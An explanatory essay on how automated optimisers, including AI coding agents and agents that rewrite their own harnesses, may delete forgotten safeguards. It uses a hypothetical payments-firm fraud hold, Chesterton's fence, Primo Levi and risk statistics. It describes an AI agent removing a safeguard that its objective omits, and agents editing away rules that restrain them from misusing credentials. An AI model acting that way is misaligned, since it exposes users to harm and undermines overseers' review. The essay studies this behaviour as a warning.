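# How automated optimisation removes undocumented safeguards from old rules, and how to tell safeguards from waste

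## What a forgotten safeguard is

A forgotten safeguard is a rule that still prevents harm, although nobody now responsible for it could say what it is for. It might be an approval step, a software check, a warning flag or a spending limit. The people who wrote it have moved on, and their explanation has been lost to those who now follow it. Other old rules only waste time and money, but they look much the same from the outside. Automated tools now help to remove old rules, and a tool that searches for savings may reach an unexplained rule before anyone who remembers its purpose does.

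### The payout hold

Suppose a payments firm pays out money to small sellers. Its software holds any large payout if the seller's bank details have just changed, and a member of staff then rings the seller on the old phone number before releasing the money. An engineer added the hold after a thief broke into a seller's account, entered his own bank details and collected the next payout. The engineer has since left. The hold is four lines of code with no comment, and the report on the fraud is in a compliance team folder.

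The firm now asks an AI agent to make payouts faster. The agent measures where payouts wait and finds that the manual check adds the most delay. Staff eventually released nearly every held payout, which is consistent with a useless check but also with one that works against a rare fraud. The agent proposes deleting the four lines. All the automatic tests pass because nobody wrote a test for that fraud, and the reviewer sees a short, tidy change, accurately described as making payouts arrive sooner.

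Real coding agents work under instructions that favour deletion. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces one agent's instructions, which list keeping unused code "just in case" as a bad habit and require the agent to delete unused code completely if it is certain that the code is unused. This is sensible advice for unused code, but the payout hold runs every day. The invented agent confused code that nothing uses with code that serves no purpose, and a search of the code can only show whether something uses it. The instructions also require small changes and forbid the agent to propose changes to code it has not read, but even a careful reading of the hold's four uncommented lines would not reveal a connection to fraud.

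A legacy rule is any inherited rule, flag, check, approval step or constraint that the people now responsible for it did not write, whatever its age. Even a six-month-old check is a legacy rule if its author has left. A safeguard is a rule that prevents or limits a harm, whether or not anyone remembers that it does. It is undocumented if the reason for it does not appear where the person or system changing it would look. The payments firm has a report on the fraud in its compliance folder, but the agent reads code and has no reason to open that folder, so the hold is undocumented for the agent.

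A legacy rule is waste if it imposes a burden and prevents nothing under present conditions. The burden alone does not make it waste. The hold takes up staff time and irritates sellers, and it would do both even if it stopped a theft every month. A firm that knows the figures might also decide that the thefts would cost less than the phone calls, and deliberately drop a working safeguard. The agent's proposal differs because nobody involved knows there is a trade-off to weigh.

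An optimiser is any automated system that changes or removes things to improve a measure, which here is the average time a payout takes. Human managers have long cut rules for the same reason, but the term covers only automated systems.

### Four things an unexplained rule can be

Even with no explanation attached, the hold could be a working safeguard. In that case, it is the only thing stopping a thief from taking the money. If someone deletes it, losses begin with the next fraud attempt, which might come a week or three years later.

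Or the hold could be a backup for another safeguard. Suppose the firm's bank has started to compare the seller's name with the name on the receiving account, and refuses the payment if they differ. Either safeguard would now stop the original fraud by itself. If the agent deletes the hold, no money goes missing, and everyone concludes that the hold was waste. This is a masked deletion, in which removing a safeguard causes no visible harm because another safeguard still prevents it. But a thief can now get paid if the bank's check fails, whereas before the hold had to fail too.

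Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, define the margin as the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would let harm through. They measured it in AI agents that log in to apps for users. The agent's notes contained another user's working password as a trap, and four written rules guarded against its use. The first named the owner of each note, the second allowed a password only if it matched the requester's own, the third required the agent to check the account after logging in, and the fourth barred it from using anyone else's credentials. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model, either of the first two rules was enough on its own to keep misuse at or below 5 per cent of runs, which the researchers counted as protected. The full set had a margin of two, so someone who deleted only one of those two rules would have seen almost no change.

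Engineers build such overlap deliberately and call it defence in depth. But removing a backup and watching what happens gives the same result as removing waste, unless the other check fails, for example because the thief has opened a bank account in the seller's name.

A third possibility is that the hold guards against a danger that has gone. The Italian chemist and writer Primo Levi described such a case in "Chromium", a chapter of *The Periodic Table* (1975), which Singer (2013) retells in *Margot Singer on Relics, Alchemy, and Primo Levi's "Chromium"*. Just after the war, Levi worked at a paint factory whose yard was piled with blocks of anti-rust paint that had set to a jelly. He traced the fault to bad batches of one ingredient, a chromate, and found that ammonium chloride would make the paint fluid again. The factory added ammonium chloride to the recipe and kept it there after the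 bad chromate ran out. Twenty years later, at a dinner of industrial chemists, Levi heard a colleague puzzle over why an anti-rust paint recipe contained a chemical more likely to rust iron than to protect it. Levi wrote that the factory was still adding it and "nobody knows why anymore". He thought the additive was useless by then and probably slightly harmful. *The Human Aspects of Chemistry and Chemical Practice* (Albertus) describes the book as loosely biographical, so this is a memoirist's account and not a factory record, but the sequence is common. The payout hold would lose its purpose in the same way if the firm stopped letting sellers change their own bank details.

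Finally, the rule may never have protected anything. Albertus gives an example from the same paint factory, where the laboratory had recorded exactly 29.5 per cent chromium oxide in every delivery of chromate. Levi grew suspicious because the deliveries came from different suppliers on different days. The instruction card told the analyst to add 23 drops of a reagent, but Levi found an older card that called for "2 or 3". Somebody had miscopied it, and 23 drops were enough to swamp the test, so bad chromate passed along with good. Nobody had ever had a reason for 23 drops, and the instruction did only harm. A similar case at the payments firm would be a hold that the engineer wrote because a director wanted to see something done by Friday. The hold could not have stopped the original fraud, because the thief had used a staff password and skipped the payout queue.

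The code could be the same four lines in all of these cases, but the conditions around it differ, and they can change while nobody touches the rule. If the bank drops its name check, a backup immediately becomes the only safeguard. Similarly, when So and colleagues kept the rules but switched to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, none of the four password rules was enough by itself. A verdict on a rule therefore holds for certain conditions and can go out of date, just as the rule can.

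The harm from deleting a working safeguard is likely to be noticeable when it comes. Keeping an obsolete one may waste resources for years without any event that draws attention to the mistake, as with the twenty years of ammonium chloride.

### What Chesterton's fence demands

The best-known advice on unexplained rules comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of *The Thing* (1929), he imagines a fence across a road. A modern sort of reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think, adding that he may let him destroy the fence once he can come back and explain its use.

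Many people know the idea as the one-line rule that you should never take down a fence until you know why someone put it up. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces that line to a 1945 notebook in which John F. Kennedy attributed it to Chesterton. The wording differs from that of the 1929 passage. The line summarises the prohibition fairly but omits Chesterton's next point, about when the fence may be removed.

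Chesterton asks reformers to learn how a thing arose and what purpose its makers had in mind before they remove it. They may then remove it if they decide that the purpose was always bad, that it has become bad, or that the thing no longer serves it. They don't have to agree with the builders or prove that the road will be safe without the fence. Chesterton even holds that the person who understands a custom is the most entitled to break it. His example is Joan of Arc, who knew why women wore skirts and did not wear one.

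On the fuller account, the reformer may remove a fence if he knows what its use once was. This resolves a small puzzle in the fable, which requires him to see the fence's use first, even though the fences most worth removing have none. Levi knew what the ammonium chloride had once been for, so he could have told the paint factory to drop it. At the payments firm, the agent or its reviewer would have to find the fraud report, work out how the theft happened, and say what stops it now. If the answer is the bank's name check, and the firm is content to rely on that alone, it can remove the hold.

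Practical versions of the principle still allow a fence to be removed. Wikipedia's *Chesterton's fence*, an advice page for the encyclopaedia's editors, asks anyone who wants to delete a seemingly pointless page or policy to research its history first and, if the original problem no longer exists, to say so in the argument for deletion. Farnam Street's *Chesterton's Fence*, a popular restatement, likewise grants that the original reason may have been a poor one or that times may have changed, and says that not every fence should stay up.

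Chesterton argues that fences do not grow by themselves and that sleepwalkers do not build them, so somebody must have had a reason for putting one up. That assumption is safe enough for fences, but it fails for the 23 drops, which a copying slip put on the card. A chemist looking for the purpose of the twenty-third drop would not find one, but the older card showed where the number came from. The principle's demand to learn how a rule arose therefore still applies, even when the rule has no purpose.

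More seriously, Chesterton has little to offer when the inquiry fails. If the engineer is unreachable and the compliance folder is gone, the fence stays. He accepts this later in the chapter, which is really a defence of the family, when he tells people who cannot see the use of the family that they had better preserve it. Keeping one unexplained fence across one road does little harm. But an organisation with thousands of unexplained rules would have to keep every piece of waste whose history it had lost, and it would have to keep more if its records were worse.

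The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had attacked that outcome three decades earlier in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He called it revolting for a law to have no better reason behind it than that it was laid down in the time of Henry IV, and more revolting still if its grounds had vanished and the rule lived on through imitation. Chesterton would also let a rule go once somebody had shown that its grounds had vanished. They disagree about rules whose grounds nobody can find. Chesterton puts the burden on whoever wants to remove such a rule, while Holmes's complaint puts at least some of it on whoever wants to keep it. Neither answer is right for every rule, and the better one depends largely on how bad the harm from removing the rule could be and how easily the firm could put it back.

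### The kinds of optimiser

In the fable, the person at the fence can go away and think before removing it. The systems that now remove rules vary widely in how much information they can gather before they act.

- A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and leaves out steps whose removal does not change the result as the programming language defines it.
- A dead-code remover deletes parts of a program that nothing else calls, or that usage records show nobody running.
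- A rule-review tool counts how often each rule in a collection, such as a hospital's drug warnings, has fired or changed a decision, and marks the idle ones for removal.
- A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs software with little supervision.
- An agent that edits its own instructions rewrites the text that guides it and keeps the new version if it scores better on a batch of tasks.

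Usage-based pruning removes items because records show no use of them, or no effect from them, over some period. Rule-review tools work this way, as do dead-code removers that rely on usage records. The payout hold would survive a count of how often it fires, since it fires constantly, but it would do badly in a count of how often it changes the outcome. A compiler would leave the hold alone because removing it would plainly change the program's behaviour. Of these tools, only the coding agent can detect that change and still delete the hold, because it also judges whether the behaviour is worth having.

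Agents that edit their own instructions can also delete the rules that restrain them. ADAS, the Darwin Gödel Machine, GEPA, ACE and Self-Harness are systems of this type, according to So and colleagues. They leave the AI model fixed and change its harness, meaning the prompts, notes and tool rules around the model. In most of these systems, a change stays only if it passes an acceptance gate, a test that compares the new harness with the old one. The four password rules were ordinary sentences in such a harness, so they could be edited like any other text there.

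Some developers have started to build protection into the tools. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes a system that marks security-critical code before an AI refines it, so that the AI does not accidentally delete a check over many rounds of changes. The system looks for functions whose names begin with words such as "validate", "sanitize" or "auth", and for patterns typical of defensive code. An AI that needs to restructure a marked function can ask to move the protection to the new version. This would catch many safeguards that are recognisable by name or pattern, but it might well miss the payout hold, which looks like a delay.

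## How rules pile up and their reasons disappear

The payout hold began as many rules do, when something went wrong and somebody wrote a rule to stop it from happening again. In *Who removes rules?*, the programmer Thorsten Ball describes the same pattern in tax law, construction and software. He argues that rules rarely come with an expiry date, and that removing one takes twice as much arguing as introducing it, because anyone who questions a rule seems to favour whatever it prevents. He spent two years persuading colleagues to drop an automatic check that banned one-letter variable names. Ball's evidence is anecdotal, but researchers have looked for the same pattern in archives, workplaces and laboratories.

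### Why rulebooks grow

Written rules are convenient for historians because organisations leave records when they create, revise and drop them. March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, used such records to study how Stanford University's written rules changed over its history. In their account, rules change as an organisation responds to problems and to pressure from inside and outside. They present their conclusions as speculations, which is appropriate for a study of one university. Records of rule changes can show when a rule ended, but not whether it was still preventing anything or whether its removal caused later trouble.

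Martin Schulz, one of the three, had earlier found in *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (1998) that organisations write new rules more slowly as their stock of existing rules grows. This is partly because people stretch old rules to cover new problems, which he found to be very common, according to a summary by Business Psychology, a digest of research for managers. Old rules therefore come to serve purposes they weren't written for. Schulz thought such rules unlikely to be the best answer to the new problems and recommended abandoning rules wholesale. He accepted that problems would appear at once, but expected new rules to fill the need quickly. That is a reasonable bet where problems are frequent and do little damage, but a poor one for the payout hold, where the first sign of trouble might be a large theft three years later.

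Drew Rae and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for this build-up in workplace safety, according to Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their definition, which covers procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. A form that a site manager fills in every morning and nobody reads would qualify.

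Clutter persists partly because organisations apply different standards to adding safety activities and removing them. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from a safety software company, reports that none of the organisations in the research demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. Attempts to simplify tended to add to the clutter because they produced over-general procedures. For example, if a company merged ten site checklists into one, every site would have to answer questions about hazards it doesn't have.

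Lingard writes that construction firms are reluctant to remove safety practices despite worrying about bloated systems. She also reports a growing view among researchers and practitioners that some of these practices may reduce an organisation's ability to limit harm. Keeping every old rule is not necessarily safe, because useless forms take supervisors away from the scaffolding.

### Experiments on adding and subtracting

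Rules might also pile up because it does not occur to people to remove them. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) first tested this idea by looking at suggestions that a new university president had collected for improving the university. Of the 651 suggestions that clearly added or removed something, only 70 (11 per cent) removed something.

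People might have thought of removing something and rejected the idea, so the researchers designed eight experiments that gave anyone who thought of it good reason to do it or say so. In the first, 197 people at an American university had to alter a Lego building so that its roof could hold a brick above a toy figure. The roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants could earn a dollar, minus ten cents for every piece they added, so the best answer was to take out the block and let the roof sit on the layer below. Of those told only what adding pieces cost, 41 per cent removed the block, compared with 61 per cent of those also told that removing pieces was free.

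Some other participants listed ideas for changing a mini-golf hole, and others made a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical in as few clicks as possible. The table gives the share of people who removed something or, for the golf hole, suggested removing at least one thing.

| Task | What the second group received | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego building | A reminder that removing pieces is free | 41% | 61% |
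| Golf hole, improve it (two experiments combined) | A reminder that they could add or take away | 28% | 43% |
| Golf hole, improve it (later experiment) | The same reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Golf hole, make it worse | The same reminder | 28% | 50% |
| Pattern of squares | Three practice puzzles | 49% | 63% |

In three further experiments with a total of 1,153 people, participants who did a distracting second task found the subtractive answer to slightly fewer puzzles, an average of 2.45 out of four, compared with 2.76 for those who did not.

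The golf reminder contained no new information about the hole, so its effect suggests that many people had not thought of removal, rather than having considered and rejected it. The effect also appeared when people were trying to make the hole worse, so a belief that more is better cannot fully explain it.

In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) objected to the experimental materials. The instructions always put "add" before "subtract", which may have made adding more prominent. The toy figure stood at the front of the Lego building and could have drawn attention away from the removable block at the back. In the puzzles, 63 per cent of the squares were already white, which encouraged people to treat the green squares as the object and add more. The researchers also argued that asking somebody to "make" or "do" something already suggests adding.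 Still, they found it intriguing that so many different tasks had produced similar results.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful attempt by Fillon and colleagues in 2022, whose participants produced 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, tested 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children aged nine or ten. Whether the Lego instructions mentioned adding or removing first made no difference, which weakens one of the objections. But the adults showed no preference for adding in the neutral square puzzles. In the Lego task, a preference appeared only when the researchers grouped people who had both added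 and removed pieces with those who had only added. Swedish adults removed more readily than Americans, though not on every puzzle, and the children added more than the adults in the square puzzles.

The samples were small, so the failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. Together, the studies suggest that people tend to overlook removal in some tasks, but the size of the effect varies too much to predict how often a manager would overlook an unnecessary approval step. Unlike people cutting old rules, the experimenters knew that the Lego block was unnecessary because they had put it there. Nobody risked removing something that prevented a rare accident, so the results help explain why people keep waste but don't show how well they recognise safeguards.

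Language models can also favour adding over removing, as Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) found when they compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. Their two studies analysed responses from 1,339 people and 1,760 model outputs, using symmetry puzzles and a task that involved editing a written summary. Both people and models added more often than they removed, and the tendency was stronger in the models. When removal was more efficient, people added less, but GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o added less in the writing task, as people did, but showed no such change in the puzzles.

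These models were answering short one-off questions and, unlike the payments firm's agent, had not been asked to cut costs or delays. An automated system with a different goal could instead lengthen a rulebook, as happens in some loops where agents edit their own rules.

### Four ways to lose a reason

A long rulebook would be less of a problem if each rule came with its explanation. Software is a good place to look for missing explanations, because programmers save changes in labelled batches called commits, each with room for a note. In *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022) interviewed 20 developers and ran two surveys with 26 respondents each. They asked how often developers needed, recorded and found the reason for a change.

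Of the developers surveyed, 56 per cent needed such reasons several times a week or more, and 71 per cent said they often or almost always recorded their own. Only 11 per cent rarely or almost never found what they were looking for. But these are developers' estimates of their own habits, and nobody checked them against the code. The researchers recruited through contacts, university mailing lists and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole. They also point out that a developer may have found a reason by asking a colleague rather than in a written record.

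A reason is easily lost if nobody writes it down. The developers divided "the reason" for a change into 15 kinds of information, but recorded some far more often than others. The software automatically records who made the change and what it altered. Developers rarely wrote down side effects, the alternatives they had rejected, or the constraints on their choice. A note on the payout hold might read "hold large payouts after a change of bank details", which only repeats what the code does. Somebody deciding whether to delete the hold would need to know that a thief had once changed bank details to steal a payout, and why the engineer chose a phone call over an automatic email.

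A reason can also be recorded somewhere with no link to the rule, like the fraud report in the compliance folder. When the researchers asked what made developers give up looking, the state of the code itself, such as an enormous commit, accounted for 20 per cent of the answers, poor or missing documentation for 19 per cent, and the effort involved for 17 per cent. In hard cases, 46 per cent of developers spent more than half an hour searching. One participant's company avoids some of this by linking every change to a numbered ticket that contains the discussion. But if the company replaced its ticket system without moving the old tickets across, developers would still see the numbers in the code but couldn't use them to find the discussions.

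The explanation can also be lost when the person who knew it leaves. Staff changes made up 12 per cent of the answers about giving up. One developer said nobody still on the team really understood a former project manager's decision, so they made a new one and carried on.

But organisations can lose knowledge without losing people. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The yards became more productive with practice, but the benefit of past production faded quickly, and the researchers did not find that worker turnover explained the loss. They inferred knowledge from productivity, so the result concerns skill at building ships, not how fast people forget why a rule exists. It is still a reason to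 doubt that low turnover alone would preserve the explanations for rules.

Written records and people's knowledge can substitute for each other. Twelve of the 46 developers who answered the question about giving up named two obstacles that had to occur together, usually missing documentation and something else, such as an author they could no longer reach. A firm with poor notes may therefore notice no problem while its long-serving engineers are around to answer questions. The gap appears when they leave, and by then nobody can fill it. This resembles a masked deletion, except that the firm has lost a backup for its knowledge rather than for a safeguard.

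In the fourth route, a rule acquires a second function, as Schulz's stretched rules did. This is harder to spot because the original explanation can survive intact. Suppose staff who ring sellers about the payout hold notice that some sound frightened or are reading from a script. The staff learn to stop payouts when a criminal seems to be forcing a seller to move money. Nobody updates the fraud report, since the code has not changed. Years later, a careful reviewer finds the report, confirms that the bank's name check now stops the original fraud, and deletes the hold. She has done what Chesterton asked but has still removed a working safeguard, because the bank's check cannot detect a seller who is acting under threat and using a genuine account.

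A reviewer needs to know a rule's history and what it does now. The staff who apply the rule may know of effects that its author never knew about, so a reviewer who searches only old documents could miss them.

### How many unexplained rules still protect anyone?

One developer in the survey could not work out why some code checked its input twice, gave up, and later removed the second check because "it made more sense". Al Safwan and colleagues use the case to show how guesswork might introduce errors, but they do not report whether this deletion caused one. The second check could have been a mistake, or it could have caught bad input that reached the program by another path.

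No study here estimates what share of unexplained rules are safeguards. Research on safety clutter comes closest because it examines whether an activity contributes to safety. Podcast notes on the original paper, *What is safety clutter?*, list contribution, confidence and consensus as the three criteria. The last two depend on what people believe about an activity. Workers are likely to know when nobody reads a form, but they may never have seen the rare accident that another step prevents. Their agreement that a step is useless is therefore better evidence about everyday hazards than about rare ones.

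A survey of clutter would wrongly include backups if it counted one of every two duplicate activities as waste. Rae says in the same notes that if two activities perform the same function, at least one of them is unnecessary. This is true of two forms that collect the same facts from a supervisor, since a supervisor who misremembers will probably make the same mistake on both. It is not true of two checks that can fail independently, such as the overlapping password rules that So and colleagues tested.

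A proper estimate would start with a random sample of an organisation's rules, because a sample drawn from complaints would contain too many irritating rules. Researchers would have to look for the reason behind each rule and then find out what the rule does now, including in rare conditions. A rule that stops one theft every few years would appear to do nothing in most one-year trials. The answer would also vary between organisations, since a hospital and a marketing agency face different risks.

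Even with a reliable figure, a firm would know little about any particular rule. If 95 of its 100 unexplained rules were waste, deleting all of them could cost more than it saved, because one of the other five might be preventing a very large loss.

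## Why an optimiser deletes what it cannot measure

The payments firm's agent proposed deleting the hold because it could measure the delay the hold caused but not the fraud it prevented. A rule's drawbacks appear every day, whereas the benefit of a safeguard is a harm that does not happen. A few sums show how badly this can mislead an optimiser. All the figures for the payments firm are invented.

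### A cheap rule against a rare loss

Suppose the phone calls cost the firm 5,000 a year, and the hold stops a 2 million fraud about once every five years. The hold then saves 400,000 a year on average, or 80 times its cost, so a manager who knew both numbers would keep it.

The agent, however, looks at the last 90 days of records and finds about 1,200 in staff costs and, very probably, no fraud. If frauds arrive independently and at a steady average rate of 0.2 a year, the firm should expect 0.2 × 90/365, or about 0.049, frauds in 90 days. If we divide the 90 days into a very large number of moments, n, each has a 0.049/n chance of containing a fraud. The chance of no fraud in the whole period is then (1 − 0.049/n)^n, which approaches e^(−0.049), or about 0.95, as n grows.

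The Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing a particular number of independent events when the average is known. For no events, the chance is e^(−rate × time). If the hold stops something once every five years on average, a 90-day review has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that it stopped nothing. The chance is 82 per cent for a one-year review and 37 per cent for a five-year review.

Real frauds may come in clusters, because a thief who finds a weakness may come back or tell his friends. If the average rate stays the same, clustering makes a review even more likely to find no fraud. The hold can also deter a thief who hears about the phone call and tries another firm instead, and no review of any length would find a record of that.

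### What a clean record can prove

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has never gone badly wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a formula now known as the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in n operations and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n.

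The formula follows from the chance of n good results in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if each operation carries a risk p. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Suppose the firm held 100 payouts during the 90 days and none was fraudulent. The upper limit on the fraud rate is then 3 per cent. The firm holds about 400 payouts a year, so its clean record is compatible with up to 12 attempted frauds a year. The true rate in the example is roughly one fraud in 2,000 held payouts, and the firm would need a clean record of about 15 years to bring the upper limit down to that rate.

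The upper limit is not an estimate, though, so it would be a mistake to multiply 12 frauds by 2 million and conclude that the hold might be worth 24 million a year. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) objects to using such limits this way out of caution, because the caution may backfire when later decisions rely on the numbers. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. If the firm applied the limit to 100 rules with equally quiet records, it would be preparing for 1,200 incidents a year.

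*The Role of Informative Priors* recommends starting from whatever is already known. Suppose the firm knows from earlier clean-ups that 20 in every 100 unexplained rules are safeguards and, for simplicity, that each safeguard stops one fraud every five years. Before the review, the hold has a 20 per cent chance of being a safeguard. The chance that it stops no fraud in 90 days is 95 per cent if it is a safeguard and 100 per cent if it is waste. After a review in which it stops none, the chance that it is a safeguard falls to (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8), or about 19 per cent, so the firm has learned almost nothing. Deleting the hold would still save 5,000 a year in phone calls and lose an expected 77,000 a year to fraud.

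### Right 97 per cent of the time and still losing money

A better tool might examine the code, the company's records and the history of each rule. Suppose it reviews 100 unexplained rules, of which 20 are safeguards and 80 are waste. If it flags 90 per cent of the waste and 10 per cent of the safeguards, it proposes deleting 72 wasteful rules and 2 safeguards, so about 97 per cent of its proposals are correct.

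Now give every rule the same costs as the payout hold, and every safeguard the same value. Deleting the 72 wasteful rules saves 360,000 a year. Losing the two safeguards costs 800,000, and the firm ends up 440,000 a year worse off. To break even, each wasteful rule would have to cost 800,000 ÷ 72, or about 11,100 a year. (These sums leave out the 5,000 a year that each deleted safeguard cost to run, which would change the result only slightly.)

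The firm might not notice its mistake for some time. Two missing safeguards let through an average of 0.4 frauds a year, so the chance of none in the first year is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. The firm will most likely see a year of savings and no harm, and may well then extend the tool to the rest of its rules.

The firm also loses money if it keeps all 100 rules, because the 80 wasteful ones cost 400,000 a year. The table compares the firm's choices with keeping every rule, first with the original frauds and then with frauds a tenth as large.

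| What the firm deletes | Yearly result if each safeguard is worth 400,000 | Yearly result if each safeguard is worth 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The 74 flagged rules | −440,000 | +280,000 |
| All 100 rules | −7,600,000 | −400,000 |
| Only the 80 wasteful rules | +400,000 | +400,000 |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, but it makes money with the smaller frauds and loses money with the larger ones. With the larger frauds, deletion pays only if the firm loses fewer than one safeguard for every 80 pieces of waste it removes, and with this tool it loses one for every 36. The tool would have to flag less than 4.5 per cent of the safeguards to be worth using unaided.

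The tool's list could still be useful. If a person could investigate each flagged rule for 2,000 and catch both safeguards, the firm would spend 148,000 once and come out ahead in the first year. A firm with the smaller frauds could reasonably skip most of that work. To choose sensibly, each firm needs a rough idea of what a mistaken deletion might cost, as well as the accuracy figure.

### When the objective omits something

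More data would not help if the agent's objective gave fraud no weight. The agent might have data showing that the hold stops thieves and still delete it, because its objective is only to speed up payouts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an AI system pursues an objective that omits some of what its user values.

In their model, the user values L features of the world, but the objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

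Their first theorem concerns a system that keeps improving its score on an objective until it settles in a final state. In that state, every feature the objective omits is at its minimum. If one weren't, the system could reduce it a little, move the freed resources to a feature the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. The payments firm's objective includes speed but not protection from fraud, so an agent that optimises for long enough will give up any protection it can exchange for speed.

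This need not be a bad outcome, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, because the omitted features might not matter much. Their second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee the user ends up worse off, by an arbitrarily large amount. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each feature becomes steadily less valuable relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If insurance capped the firm's fraud losses at a small sum, this second condition would not be met.

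They illustrate the result with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four amounts. They represent limited attention by requiring that the squares of these amounts add up to no more than 100. The highest total is therefore 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, it reaches about 7.1 of each, leaving nothing for diversity or well-being, and the total is only about 14. In their simulation, the total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly. It eventually fell below its starting point whichever two features the objective included.

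Because of the early rise, a firm that has never cleaned up its rulebook may gain from crude pruning, at least for a while. The theorem describes only where unlimited optimisation ends, and one proposed deletion is far from that limit. But an agent that measures only speed has no reason to remove the waste before the safeguards, and the firm may not know when it has gone too far. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate this turning point in advance and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. The paper also predicts an irreversible loss of control, which depends on further assumptions about how capable AI systems behave, but the payments firm's problem can arise without those assumptions.

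The problem also arises outside AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects badly specified objectives with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one person sets incentives for another whose actions she can only partly observe. A manager paid a bonus for faster payouts would have the same incentive to delete the hold.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the system leave every omitted feature unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. But someone has to know which features to hold constant, and the researchers expect that set to be large and unknown. Telling the payments agent not to weaken fraud protection would help only if the agent identified a four-line delay as fraud protection.

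The second remedy is for a person to check the system regularly, and to change its objective or switch it off. In the worst case, the system could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first check, and the only safe choice would be never to start it. But if the system sacrifices features its objective omits only in exchange for something the objective includes, each step can be an improvement. This requires that the objective include the features that matter most at the moment and that the system move slowly enough between checks.

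This remedy depends on the model's assumption that the person sees the state of the world at every check, including the omitted features. That assumption fails for the payout hold, because the person at the payments firm sees only whether money has gone missing. With one attempted fraud every five years, her quarterly check will usually show zero losses even if protection collapsed months earlier.

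### Reading preferences from the existing state

If nobody can list everything that matters, an optimiser might work some of it out from the way people have left things. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the fragile vase in its path. She has been walking around the room for some time and would probably have broken the vase by now if she hadn't been taking care. Since the vase is intact, the robot can infer that she wants it whole.

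The researchers turned this into an algorithm that calculates, for many possible sets of preferences, how likely a person with those preferences would be to leave the room as the robot finds it. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that could have ended in the present state. It then selects the preferences that make the present state most likely and combines them with the robot's instructions.

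The researchers compared the algorithm with two methods that discourage change, in small simulated worlds. One method penalised any difference from the room's original state. It made the robot immediately break a moving toy train to keep it in the same place. The second method penalised actions that made other states unreachable. It protected both the vase and the train, but would not put a fresh battery in the train unless the instructions rewarded keeping it running. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery had gone and the train was still running, so it supplied the other battery.

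This is better than freezing every old rule, because the algorithm can distinguish changes people would welcome from changes they would resent. Applied to the payout hold, it would treat the hundreds of phone calls the firm paid for each year as evidence that the firm valued what they achieved.

But the inference fails when people never had a chance to disturb the thing. In another of the simulated rooms, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The algorithm inferred that she didn't care about it, and the robot broke it. Many legacy rules are like that vase. Nobody ever considered deleting them, so their survival is not evidence that anybody wanted them.

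Unlike a vase in a busy room, which stays whole only if people avoid it, a rule in a computer program stays until somebody removes it. A rule's survival is therefore stronger evidence of its value if keeping it takes regular effort, as with a safety inspection that managers have to pay for each year, or if reviewers examined it and decided to keep it. Survival is weak evidence for a forgotten line of code that takes no effort to keep. Even regular effort can mislead, since Levi's paint factory kept buying ammonium chloride for twenty years after it stopped needing it.

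When the algorithm did not know where Alice had started, it allowed for routes that passed close to the distant vase, and the robot avoided breaking it. Similarly, a firm that doesn't know whether anyone has reviewed a rule should allow for the chance that someone reviewed it and kept it for a reason.

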